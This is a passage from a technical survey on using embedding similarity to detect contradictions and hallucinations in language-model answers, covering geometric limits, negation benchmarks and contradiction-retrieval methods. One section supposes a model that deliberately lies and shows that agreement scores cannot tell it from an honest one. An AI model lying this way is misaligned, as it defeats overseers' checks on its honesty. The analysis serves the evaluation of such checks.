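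The construction behind Bilu and Linial's result about orderings could still put every contradictory pair farther apart than every unrelated pair, and every unrelated pair farther apart than every paraphrase. But it fits n texts into n dimensions by squeezing all their cosines between −1/n and 0. For 1,000 texts, the cosines of a paraphrase and a contradiction would differ by at most 0.001. Bilu and Linial also show that, when n is large, almost every ordering of the distances needs about n/2 dimensions or more. Real logical relations are more regular than a random ordering, so this result does not show how many dimensions they would need.

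Defenders of agreement scores can point out that sampled answers share a prompt, so they are seldom as unrelated as a population figure and a recipe, but the answers can still differ in emphasis, detail or length and all be true. A narrower follow-up question, such as one asking only for the year in which the Western Empire fell, leaves fewer ways for true answers to differ. The person running the check then has to know which point to ask about, and "476" still has to match "the late fifth century".

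Critics also object that cosine is symmetric. This is a problem for entailment, which often runs only one way, as from a full date to its year. It is not a problem for contradiction, because if one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. Sankalpana and colleagues present the symmetry of their embedding score as an improvement on NLI models, whose output can change when the two texts are swapped. Their argument is reasonable for contradiction. When *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on mathematical sentences, about a tenth of their contradiction judgements changed with the order of the sentences. Since contradiction does not depend on order, those changes are errors by the models.

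### If contradiction meant opposite directions

Cosines can be negative, so a model could in principle use values below zero only for contradictions. Paraphrases would then have cosines near 1, unrelated texts near 0 and contradictory texts near −1. This works well for a statement and its negation, because reversing a vector twice restores its original direction, just as negating a statement twice restores the original claim.

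Representing contradiction as opposite directions fails when a question has three or more possible answers. Suppose three samples name Paris, Lyon and Marseille as the capital of France, so that each contradicts the other two. If the embeddings for Lyon and Marseille both point in the opposite direction from the one for Paris, they point in the same direction as each other. The problem remains when the directions are only approximately opposite. If Lyon and Marseille each have a cosine similarity of −0.9 with Paris, Schubert's inequality implies that their cosine similarity with each other is at least 0.62.

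The general limit follows from the fact that a squared length cannot be negative. Take n embeddings u₁, …, uₙ of length 1 and add them up. The squared length of the sum contains each vector's product with itself, which is 1, and each pair's cosine twice:

|u₁ + … + uₙ|² = n + 2 × (sum of cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs) ≥ 0

The sum of the cosines is therefore at least −n/2. Dividing by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, gives

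mean cosine ≥ −1/(n − 1)

| Number of rival answers | Lowest possible mean cosine | Angle if all pairs are equally far apart |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.33 | 109° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96° |
| 50 | −0.02 | 91° |

The mean reaches this limit whenever the vectors add up to zero. If all the angles must also be equal, the vectors point to the corners of a regular shape, such as a triangle for three answers or a tetrahedron for four. For fifty possible years of the same event, the angle between any two vectors could then be at most 91°, close to the 90° that the scheme reserves for unrelated texts.

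The same number appears in the theory of how embedding models learn. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that, for one form of contrastive training with C classes, the best possible result gives all members of a class the same vector and any two classes a cosine of −1/(C − 1). *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding result for training without classes, where the usual contrastive loss is lowest when matched texts have the same vector and any two unmatched texts have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), with n the size of the training set. For a million training examples, that cosine is about −0.000001.

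In this ideal case, the model would treat a contradiction and an irrelevant text alike if the training data counted both as unmatched. Pushing unmatched texts farther apart would not help. Lee and colleagues prove that matched texts can no longer coincide if the average cosine between unmatched texts falls below −1/(n − 1). Real models have too few dimensions to reach this ideal for a million texts.

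The limit on mutual opposition applies when each answer is represented by one direction in a single shared space. One way around it is to split the question into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital Paris?", "Is it Lyon?" and "Is it Marseille?" Each question could then have its own axis, with yes and no at opposite ends. This requires a list of the rival answers, or a way to extract them from the samples, and the test would then compare the extracted claims instead of the whole texts.

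### What an average hides

The derivation also shows how little information a mean cosine retains. Rearranged, it gives

mean cosine = (|u₁ + … + uₙ|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

The mean pairwise cosine similarity of a set of answers depends only on the number of answers and the length of the sum of their normalized embeddings. Suppose ten answers split evenly into two groups with exactly opposite embeddings, while another ten all disagree with one another and have embeddings spread evenly in different directions. In both cases, the embeddings sum to zero and the mean is −0.11.

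A lone dissenter is the more common problem. Suppose nine of ten answers give the same dose for a medicine and one gives a dangerous dose. The nine have a cosine of 0.95 with one another, and the tenth has a cosine of 0.90 with each of them. The mean is

(36 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.90) / 45 = 0.94

The dissenting answer lowers the mean only from 0.95 to 0.94, and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the set would pass *CHECKEMBED*'s rule of thumb for a good answer.

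A single dissenting answer lowers the mean pairwise cosine similarity less as the sample grows, so drawing more answers does not make it easier to see in the mean. Among N answers, the dissenting one is in 2/N of all pairs, so it lowers the mean by 2/N times the gap in cosine similarity between pairs without it and pairs with it. With a gap of 0.05, the mean falls by 0.01 for ten answers, 0.005 for twenty and 0.001 for a hundred.

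This argument applies to averages, but each answer can also be scored separately. The dissenter's mean cosine with the other nine answers is 0.90, while each of the nine has a mean of 0.944, a difference more than four times as large as the drop in the overall mean. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) develops such a score. It uses the similarities between answers to place them in a space, then measures each one's distance from the centre of the set. These distances cannot be read directly as probabilities, but the paper shows that a simple calibration can turn them into estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct.

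Scoring each answer separately brings back the problem of innocent differences, since the most distant of ten harmless answers may just be the longest. Separate scores can also identify the odd one out without showing which side is right, because the nine answers that agree may all repeat the same common mistake. Flagging the set if any pair looks contradictory produces more false alarms as the set grows. Song, Son and Lee (2025) raise this objection to checking every pair in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs and its errors are independent, it will flag 36% of harmless sets of ten answers and 85% of harmless sets of twenty.

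### Conflicts that no pair contains

Some sets of statements are impossible although every pair in them is compatible. Suppose three reports describe a plant at the same moment:

1. The valve is open or the alarm is on.
2. The valve is closed.
3. The alarm is off.

The first two statements are both true if the valve is closed and the alarm is on. The first and third are both true if the valve is open and the alarm is off. The second and third are both true if the valve is closed and the alarm is off. All three cannot be true together, because the second and third rule out both possibilities in the first. A perfect contradiction detector that checked every pair would find no contradiction.

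Combining the pairwise results differently does not help. Changing the third report to "The pump is off" makes the set consistent, but an ideal NLI model would still label every pair neutral in both directions. Any score that uses only these labels must therefore give the two sets the same value. This applies to semantic entropy and to the version of Kernel Language Entropy that counts each neutral label as half a point.

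Checking larger groups doesn't solve the problem in general either. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that for every N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is impossible. For example, with N = 4, suppose four people work in a building with three floors, and six claims state, for each pair of people, that the two work on different floors. The six claims cannot all be true, because four people would need four floors. But any five can be true together, because the two people in the missing claim can share a floor, so checking every group of five would miss the contradiction.

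He and colleagues also describe a chain of claims that can be compared to a row of switches. Each claim states whether a switch has the same setting as the one before it or a different one, and the last claim links back to the first. The chain is consistent only if the number of "different" claims is even. Changing "the same" to "different" in any one claim makes a consistent chain inconsistent, however long it is.

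Sampled answers to a short question rarely cause this problem. If every answer names one city as the capital, an inconsistent set always contains two answers that name different cities. Joint inconsistency matters more when the answers are long, or when an evaluator pools many separate claims. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives an example from document search. In one document, the Smith family always takes winter holidays in the tropics, and in another, the family skis every winter. The two conflict only when combined with a third document, in which the Smiths take just one holiday a year, always in winter. Even then, they might ski near home without taking a holiday, so the three documents contradict each other only in the looser sense that they are very unlikely to all be true.

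People also find such conflicts hard to see. Gokul and colleagues showed two expert annotators sets of generated documents that were all supposed to contain a conflict. The annotators found the conflict in 84 of 100 examples where it lay within one document or between two, but in only 17 of 40 where it involved three. Some of the missed cases may have been faulty, since in one published example of a three-way conflict the first two documents are identical and so cannot exclude each other.

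A checker can find this kind of contradiction by reading the statements together. Given the first two valve reports as one text, it can infer that the alarm must be on and detect that the third report contradicts this. It may need to examine many groups, since twenty answers form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three. Researchers have also trained models that assess a whole set at once. The impossibility applies to judgements about pairs, so a trained model that takes all the embeddings together as input could in principle recover the logic, if the vectors kept enough detail about each statement.

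### When honest and lying models give the same answers

Suppose two models answer questions about a bridge, and both always say that it passed its inspection. The first has received a forged report and internally represents the claim as true. The second has the real report, internally represents the claim as false, and lies. If both models use each possible wording with the same probability, they are equally likely to produce any given set of ten answers.

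An agreement score is computed from those answers, so it also has the same distribution for both models. At any threshold, the score flags the lying and honest models equally often, so its AUROC is 0.5. More samples or a better embedding model would not change this. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the general principle that if two hypotheses about a model lead to identical distributions of everything an evaluator can observe, no decision rule based on those observations can separate them.

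In practice the two distributions may differ a little, and the total variation distance measures by how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Researchers worked out its consequences while studying how to tell text written by people from text written by AI, but the mathematics holds for any two sources. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) summarises one result: a detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most this distance. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives the corresponding limit on the AUROC:

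AUROC ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

Here δ is the total variation distance. If δ = 0.1, no detector that sees one answer can achieve an AUROC above 0.595.

More samples help unless δ is exactly zero. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves this by counting answers. If δ = 0.1, there is some set of answers that one model gives 10 percentage points more often than the other, such as answers that mention the date of the inspection. The evaluator counts how many of n samples fall into this set and puts the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. The probability of an error is then at most exp(−nδ²/2) for either model. This bound is about 5% with 600 samples, but about 95% with ten, which is too high to be useful. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/δ², so a difference ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many.

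This method works only if the evaluator knows both distributions well enough to choose what to count. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the earlier proofs assume known distributions. Someone who suspects a model of lying usually has no honest copy of the model to compare it with.

Agreement scores can fail to distinguish an honest model from a lying one even when their answers never overlap. Suppose the honest model always answers "Paris" and the lying one always answers "Lyon". The total variation distance between their answer distributions is 1, so a single answer is enough to tell them apart. But both models have a mean cosine of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, because these scores compare each model's answers only with one another, and those answers are identical.

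Both problems can be addressed with information from outside the set of answers. A reference work can show that "Lyon" is false, but not whether the model lied or made a mistake. The MASK benchmark separates lies from errors by using the model's answers to other prompts as evidence of what it represents as true. Two models that give the same answers to one prompt may well differ on another. Asking the model how confident it is may not help. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that across four model families, stated confidence was higher for fabricated answers than for correct ones. Its AUROC for detecting correct answers was only 0.28 to 0.36.

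Mason and Anand suggest that evaluators use the model's token probabilities as well as its text. They measured how spread out those probabilities were at each token and obtained an AUROC of 0.757. They study invented answers rather than lies. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. A model given only the question must produce the same probabilities in either case, so it cannot reliably do both.

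Strictly, this argument also applies to token probabilities, because a fixed model computes the same probabilities whether or not Dr. Yamamoto exists. They can help only because training tends to make a model assign different probabilities to things it has learned than to things it makes up. The result on invented answers does not show whether the probabilities also differ between an honest answer and a deliberate lie.

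## Tests on pairs of texts: negations, opposites and plausible false answers

The geometry of an embedding space allows a statement and its contradiction to be far apart, so researchers run experiments to find out whether real models place them close together. They usually take a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a sentence that contradicts it, then check whether the paraphrase or the contradiction has the higher cosine similarity with the original. If contradiction lowers similarity, the paraphrase should score higher nearly every time.

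### Negation against paraphrase

A 2025 comparison of ten embedding models uses a benchmark of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity of meaning. It adds a negation of the first sentence in each pair, then compares that sentence's cosine similarity to its partner with its cosine similarity to its negation. In an example about a polar bear, the model gte-base gives the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

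These cosines are enough to compute the semantic isotropy score of Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which a higher value means less agreement:

| Pair | Cosine | Eigenvalues | Isotropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and paraphrase | 0.82 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.44 |
| Sentence and negation | 0.94 | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.19 |

The paraphrase gets a more suspicious score than the contradiction, so any threshold that flags the contradiction also flags the paraphrase. Mean cosine ranks the two pairs in the same wrong order.

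Among the pairs that people rated most dissimilar, the negation was closer to the first sentence than the partner was in 99.27% of cases. Among roughly similar pairs, it was still closer in 51.57%. The partner was usually closer only among the most similar pairs, which are close to paraphrases. It was closer in 77.25% of those cases, averaged over eight recent general-purpose models that ranged from 73% to 84%. Two older models averaged 73%.

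The 99.27% figure is reasonable for a similarity measure, because a sentence shares a topic with its negation but not with an unrelated sentence. But it also means that any threshold that flags contradictions of this kind will flag changes of subject too, since unrelated texts are much further apart.

Sampled answers to one prompt probably resemble the roughly similar pairs most, since they share a subject and differ in detail, and accuracy on those pairs was close to chance. Even the 77.25% slightly overstates how well the method would work in practice, because it comes from a choice between two candidates, where guessing gives 50%. Someone checking sampled answers has no known paraphrase to compare with and has to rely on a fixed threshold.

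Longer sentences can make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives two sentences of more than 40 words about Fulbright grants, identical except that funding "may be available" in one and "may very well be available" in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

*The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that embed descriptions of sounds. In one of them, WAVE-7B, the embeddings reflected which sounds a description mentioned more than which of them it ruled out. Switching a description between affirming and negating a sound changed the embedding only 12% as much as replacing the sound with another. Moving the negation from one sound to another, as from "rain but no thunder" to "thunder but no rain", also left the embeddings close, with a similarity of 0.90.

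### Opposites, swapped roles and word order

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models on several kinds of contradiction besides negation. Their software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one element and generates a new sentence from the result. It can negate a verb, substitute an antonym, swap two participants, delete a detail or replace a word with a more general one. The main test keeps only sentences that an NLI model labels a contradiction with more than 90% confidence. Two people examined 200 of the results and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them, although the new sentences were often less fluent.

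One test item starts with the sentence "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it." The paraphrase is "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", and the altered version inserts "don't" before "need". An embedding model passes if it places the original closer to the paraphrase than to the altered version.

The results depended heavily on how the paraphrases were worded. In one collection, the original and its paraphrase shared 90% of their distinct words on average, and the 29 models passed about 92% of the items. In the other, where a chatbot had written the paraphrases, the overlap was 40% and the average pass rate was 58%. The best model there, sentence-t5-large, passed 82% of the items, and the worst passed 33%. Both collections used the same kinds of alterations and differed mainly in how far the wording of the true paraphrase was from the original.

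In Li and colleagues' test, an embedding model makes an error when it scores an altered sentence at least as high as a paraphrase. Swapped participants, such as "the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger", caused the most errors per item, and negations the fewest. Swaps made up about 15% of the items and 21% of the errors, while negations made up about 37% of the items and 29.17% of the errors. Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that negations and antonyms are especially hard for embedding models. Antonyms account for 30.96% of the errors, but this figure and the one for negations are shares of all errors, not error rates, since the figures for the five kinds of edit add up to 100%. Antonyms and negations were also the most common edits in the test.

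Other tests of word order point the same way. Jina AI, a company that develops embedding models, published these cosines for one of its own:

| Sentences | Cosine |
|---|---|
| "She ate dinner before watching the movie" / the same two events in the opposite order | 0.98 |
| "Coffee tastes better than tea" / "Tea tastes better than coffee" | 0.95 |
| "She flew from Paris to Tokyo" / "She drove from Tokyo to Paris" | 0.94 |

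The sentences about dinner contradict each other if they describe the same evening, and the sentences about coffee contradict each other if they describe the same person's taste. The sentences about journeys do not, because someone could make both journeys. The model gives all three pairs about the same score.

The company also shuffled the words of 180 sentences at random. The average cosine similarity between a sentence and its shuffled version was 0.95 for three-token sentences and 0.87 for thirty-token sentences, even though most of the shuffled versions were nonsense. Larger models did only slightly better.

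Embeddings taken from large language models are a partial exception. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared five conventional sentence encoders with eight of these newer embeddings. One test replaced a word with its antonym, such as changing "fewer than a dozen" FBI agents to "more than a dozen", and checked whether the original sentence was closer to a paraphrase than to the antonym version. With the conventional encoders, the antonym version was usually closer. Most of the newer embeddings also failed, and only those from LLaMA-2 showed some ability to separate the two. On jumbled word order, several language models did noticeably better than the conventional encoders, and Mahajan and colleagues suggest this may be because language models are trained to predict each next word. All thirteen fell short on at least one of the study's five criteria, though most scored well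 on a popular benchmark for sentence embeddings.

### Separating wording from meaning

A weakness of these tests is that a negation usually keeps almost all of the original words, while a paraphrase replaces many of them. When the negation's embedding is closer to the original's than the paraphrase's is, the model may be unable to represent the contradiction, or it may represent it but give more weight to the change in wording.

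Frias (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*. The test set has four variants of each of 20 original instructions or hypotheses: one that agrees and one that conflicts in nearly the same words, and one of each in very different words. Embeddings look very poor when the test compares only the natural cases, which are conflicts in similar words and agreements in different words. Across nine model configurations and two tasks, the AUROC for this comparison was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 results and at most 0.04 in the rest. This means that all or nearly all of the conflicting texts were closer to their originals than the agreeing texts were.

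Once Frias held the overlap in words constant, the same configurations ranged from 0.44 to 0.815. The two strongest, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both kinds shared most of their words with the original. Some embedding models therefore represent negation fairly well, although cosine similarity is more sensitive to wording than to negation. The test used only ten pairs for each combination of task and variant, one person labelled them, and one model generated the texts, so the exact figures could easily change.

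An agreement score lacks this advantage, because nobody matches the wording of sampled answers in advance. The best cosine threshold for separating agreement from conflict differed by a median of 0.26 between pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, which is larger than most of the differences the score is supposed to detect. Frias tried using software to measure word overlap and adjust for it. The adjusted rule scored 0.75 on the texts first used to examine it and 0.53 on texts written separately, where guessing gives 0.5. An NLI model did no better on the separate texts. Its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.53, though with only 40 items the true value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.71.

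The study also tests a deployed guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 faithful ones. It flagged none of them, because the lowest cosine in the whole set was 0.83. One rewrite replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" for participants who report chest tightness, and had a cosine of 0.96. Even a threshold chosen using the correct answers gave a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. The guard's embedding model was one of those that performed at chance in the matched test.

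Weakened obligations were among the hardest changes to detect. Replacing "must" with "should" moved the embedding less than a rewrite that kept the meaning did in nearly every comparison. Changed quantities and units were almost as hard to detect, which matters when two sampled answers give different doses or years.

### Why training on similarity produces this

Contrastive training can treat two texts as a matched pair even if they disagree. For example, when a post is paired with a comment that rejects it, training still moves their embeddings closer together. The unmatched texts are mostly about other topics, so a model can do very well at this task by learning topics. Training therefore does little to make a single "not" affect an embedding more than a dozen shared words do.

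Antonyms can also get similar embeddings, a problem researchers noticed in older models. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021, first published in a journal in 2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues attribute this to models learning words from their contexts. Words such as "increase" and "decrease" occur in much the same contexts, so these models give them similar vectors. In all six models they tested, both negated pairs and antonym pairs had higher average cosines than pairs that experts had rated highly similar. With sent2vec, the averages were 0.97 for negations, 0.98 for antonyms and 0.71 for the similar pairs. These averages come from only 13, 7 and 11 pairs, and the study did not match the groups for wording.

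Embedding models handle negations and opposites very differently depending on their training, which is good evidence that training causes the errors. *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduced SemAntoNeg, a benchmark of 3,152 questions. Each gives a sentence and three options, for example "I'm guilty" with the options "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last has the same meaning, and it combines a negation with an antonym. Choosing at random would score 33.3%. The most downloaded embedding model in the paper's list, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9% because it almost always preferred an option with the opposite meaning. A model fine-tuned on natural language inference (NLI) data, in which people have labelled contradictions, scored 93.6%.

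That sensitivity may come with weaker performance on paraphrases. One of the NLI-trained models scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on an ordinary paraphrase test, where models trained for paraphrasing exceed 90%.

Defenders of embeddings can argue that the vector often already contains the information needed to tell such texts apart, but plain cosine similarity uses it poorly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this for the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept's name moved the embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Cosine similarity can still be high after such a shift, since two vectors of length 1 that are 0.31 apart have a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

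The ten-model comparison tests this reply by re-weighting the dimensions without changing the embedding model. It uses training examples to measure how much each dimension helps to rank a paraphrase above a negation, then gives the most helpful dimensions larger weights before computing the cosine. On the most similar pairs, average accuracy for the eight general-purpose models rose from 77% to 82%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point.

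The gain was larger on SemAntoNeg, where weights learned from 200 of the test's questions raised the average score from 59% to 74%. The score of gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, a larger embedding model built on a language model, rose from 82% to 87%. Training on 1,000 questions instead of 200 added little.

This does recover the negation signal, but it depends on having the right kind of examples. Weights learned from the simple negations improved the SemAntoNeg average by only about two points. The bigger gain came from training and testing on questions with the same construction, and Vahtola and colleagues had warned that a model would quickly overfit to that construction. Neither test includes two answers that conflict because they give different years.

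Retraining the embedding model has a similar limit. Jina AI fine-tuned one of its models on about 11,000 examples, 10,000 of them negations. The cosine between "He is standing by the table" and "He is standing far from the table" fell from 0.91 to 0.45, but for the sentences about dinner and the movie it fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also trains on hedged sentences, so that "I will probably go to school" ends up closer to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" does. This teaches the model to distinguish hedges from negations instead of responding the same way to any inserted word.

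### Plausible false answers checked against a source

The contradictions discussed so far were sentences that researchers or their software altered on purpose. Errors in the output of language models may be easier to detect if they bring in outside material, or harder if they read like correct answers. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, studied systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and tested whether a score could identify answers that the documents do not support. This task is in one respect easier than comparing sampled answers with one another, because the detector can use the evidence.

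The main score is the average of three parts. One is the embedding distance between the answer and the closest document. Another uses an NLI model to find the sentence in the answer with the least support, and the third counts words in the answer that resemble nothing in the documents. Sinha set the threshold separately for each dataset so that the score would catch about 95% of the unsupported answers, then measured how many supported ones it flagged by mistake:

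| Dataset | Unsupported answers | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | Written by ChatGPT | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Written by several language models | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |

The score separated the swapped answers perfectly, averaging 0.49 for them and 0.11 for correct ones. Embeddings are good at detecting that an answer belongs to a different question, even one from the same general field. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for wrong answers and 0.30 for correct ones, and to catch 95% of the errors Sinha had to lower the threshold so far that it also flagged every correct answer.

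A looser target did not help. At the threshold where the score caught 81% of the errors on HaluEval, it also flagged 90% of the correct answers, so a correct answer was slightly more likely to be flagged than a wrong one. The average scores don't show this, because they are a little higher for the wrong answers.

The other two datasets give rougher estimates. The RAGTruth figure is based on 65 supported answers, so the true rate is somewhere between 77% and 95%. In WikiBio, 92% of the 238 biographies contain errors, so only about 19 without errors were available to measure false positives.

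On HaluEval, embedding distance alone had a false positive rate of 100%, as did a newer and larger embedding model from OpenAI. Sinha presents these results as a limit of embeddings, but the NLI score alone also reached 100%, although an NLI model reads the answer and the document together. A combination of two NLI models caught 93% of the errors with a false positive rate of 57%, which is still too high for most uses. Reading the texts together makes it possible to find a contradiction, but a particular model may still miss it.

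The best result came from asking a language model, GPT-4o-mini, whether each answer was faithful to its document. It wrongly flagged only 7% of the correct answers and caught 67% of the errors. Embeddings flagged 100% of the correct answers, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the embedding score had to catch 95% of the errors. Sinha estimates that the main embedding score would still flag about 78% of correct answers if it had to catch only 67% of the errors. The language model therefore does much better even on equal terms, though it still misses a third of the errors.

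In Sinha's paper, unsupported texts score higher on average than supported ones on both datasets, at 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. These averages don't fit the paper's explanation that the direction of the score is reversed on WikiBio. The gap is about three times as large on WikiBio, but it runs in the same direction.

A larger gap still fits the simpler part of the explanation, that invented material is more likely to move an answer away from its source. In a manual check of 30 examples from each dataset, Sinha found that 73% of the WikiBio errors were invented biographical facts, such as awards, while 87% of the HaluEval errors were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Sinha also predicts that embedding-based detection will get worse as language models improve, because better models make more plausible errors. The evidence for this prediction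 is weaker, since GPT-3's biographies and ChatGPT's answers differ in task and length as well as in model.

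## Embeddings trained to find contradictions

Researchers working on contradiction retrieval have tried to train embeddings that show whether two texts on the same topic agree. Two of their methods, SparseCL and MOLDCAST, train a second set of vectors on examples of contradictions and use a formula other than cosine similarity to compare them. Cosine similarity still finds passages on the right topic, and the other formula is meant to pick out those that disagree with the query.

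### SparseCL: differences in a few entries

Xu and colleagues start from an idealised picture in which each entry of an embedding stands for one aspect of meaning. Two contradictory texts on the same subject would then match in most entries and differ sharply in a few. Real embeddings aren't organised this way, so SparseCL trains a second encoder to produce the pattern. It measures the pattern with Hoyer sparsity, which for the difference x between two embeddings with d entries is

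H(x) = (√d − |x|₁/|x|₂) / (√d − 1)

Here |x|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and |x|₂ is the length of x. With four entries, √d is 2 and the formula reduces to 2 − |x|₁/|x|₂:

| Difference between two embeddings | Sum of absolute values | Length | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

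The first and last differences have the same length. If the embeddings have length 1, both pairs have a cosine of 0.5, and only the sparsity of the differences distinguishes them.

Training uses a contrastive loss with sparsity in place of similarity, and it reverses the usual roles. A text's contradiction counts as its match, and a paraphrase counts as a text to keep apart from it. Xu and colleagues report the median sparsity on one of their test sets before and after this training:

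| | Unrelated pairs | Paraphrases | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| After training | 0.212 | 0.281 | 0.632 |

A vector of 768 random numbers from a normal distribution also has a sparsity of about 0.21. Before training, the differences therefore had no more structure than noise by this measure, whether the texts agreed, disagreed or were unrelated.

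Sparsity also avoids the transitivity problem. If A = (1, 0, 0, …, 0), B = (1, 0, ε, …, ε) and C = (0, 1, 0, …, 0), where ε is tiny, then A and B differ by the same small amount in nearly every entry, so the sparsity of their difference is close to 0. A and B each differ from C mainly in the first two entries, so the sparsity of those differences is close to 1. A and B can therefore both contradict C without contradicting each other.

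The final score, cos + αH, adds cosine similarity to sparsity (H), with the weight α tuned on separate data. *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, gives an example from a collection of debates. For one argument, cosine alone ranked the counter-argument fourth, behind three paraphrases. The closest paraphrase had a cosine of 0.940 and a sparsity of 0.374, while the counter-argument had 0.794 and 0.499. With α = 1.78, the counter-argument scores 1.68 and the paraphrase 1.61.

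### MOLDCAST: clashing values

Banerjee and Usbeck published MOLDCAST in December 2026. It describes each text by a number of slots. In each slot, a text has a commitment a, between 0 and 1, for how far it fills the slot, and a value v, a short list of numbers for what it fills the slot with. The clash between a query q and a stored passage d is

K(q, d) = (1/n) Σ a_q a_d |v_q − v_d|², summed over the n slots

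A slot adds to the clash only if both texts give it a value and the values differ. Suppose the only slot is a town's population in 2010, in thousands. The query is "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010."

| Stored passage | Commitment and value | Clash with the query |
|---|---|---|
| "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200." | 1 and 1.2 | (1.2 − 1.2)² = 0 |
| "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010." | 1 and 1.4 | (1.2 − 1.4)² = 0.04 |
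| A soup recipe | 0 and any value | 0 |

As in SparseCL, the score is the cosine plus α times the clash. The contradiction can therefore score higher than the paraphrase even if its cosine is slightly lower.

Search software for large collections can compute inner products very quickly, and the clash can be written as one. Expanding the square gives

|v_q − v_d|² = |v_q|² + |v_d|² − 2 v_q · v_d

Every term on the right is a product of something that depends only on the query and something that depends only on the passage. For one slot, the two sets of factors form these vectors:

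- Query: k = (a, a|v|², −2av)
- Stored passage: m = (a|v|², a, av)

The query about 1,200 residents becomes (1, 1.44, −2.4), and the stored passage about 1,400 becomes (1.96, 1, 1.4). Their inner product is 1.96 + 1.44 − 3.36 = 0.04, the same clash as before. The stored paraphrase becomes (1.44, 1, 1.2), and its inner product with the query is 1.44 + 1.44 − 2.88 = 0.

A text can have a contradiction score of 0 with itself because the model gives it one vector as a query and a different vector as a stored passage.

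The version with 16 slots of 8 numbers stores 928 numbers per passage, including the ordinary embedding, while SparseCL stores 1,536. It can also score a whole collection directly, whereas SparseCL first uses cosine to select 1,000 candidates and then reranks them, because sparsity is not an inner product. Both methods take much less computation than processing every pair of texts together. In a test by Xu and colleagues, comparing one text with 100 stored embeddings took about 3 milliseconds, while a model that processed each pair took 0.9 seconds.

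### Results on the first benchmarks

The two methods share three benchmarks. ArguAna contains arguments and counter-arguments from a debating website. For the other two, Xu and colleagues took passages from the question-answering collections MSMARCO and HotpotQA and had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each. One paraphrase serves as the query, and the search should return the contradictions ahead of the other paraphrases. The measure, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Banerjee and Usbeck ran all three scores with the same base embedding model:

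| Score | ArguAna | MSMARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.657 | 0.600 | 0.597 |
| SparseCL | 0.704 | 0.909 | 0.966 |
| MOLDCAST | 0.686 | 0.927 | 0.957 |

When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned this embedding model on the same examples but kept cosine similarity, its score on MSMARCO fell from 0.600 to 0.527. With "Not true:" added before each query in both training and testing, it scored 0.611, and two other embedding models scored 0.858 and 0.881. The prefix gives a text different vectors as a query and as a stored passage, so these results suggest that cosine similarity can also find contradictions when the two vectors can differ. On ArguAna, however, all three models did worse after fine-tuning with the prefix than without any fine-tuning.

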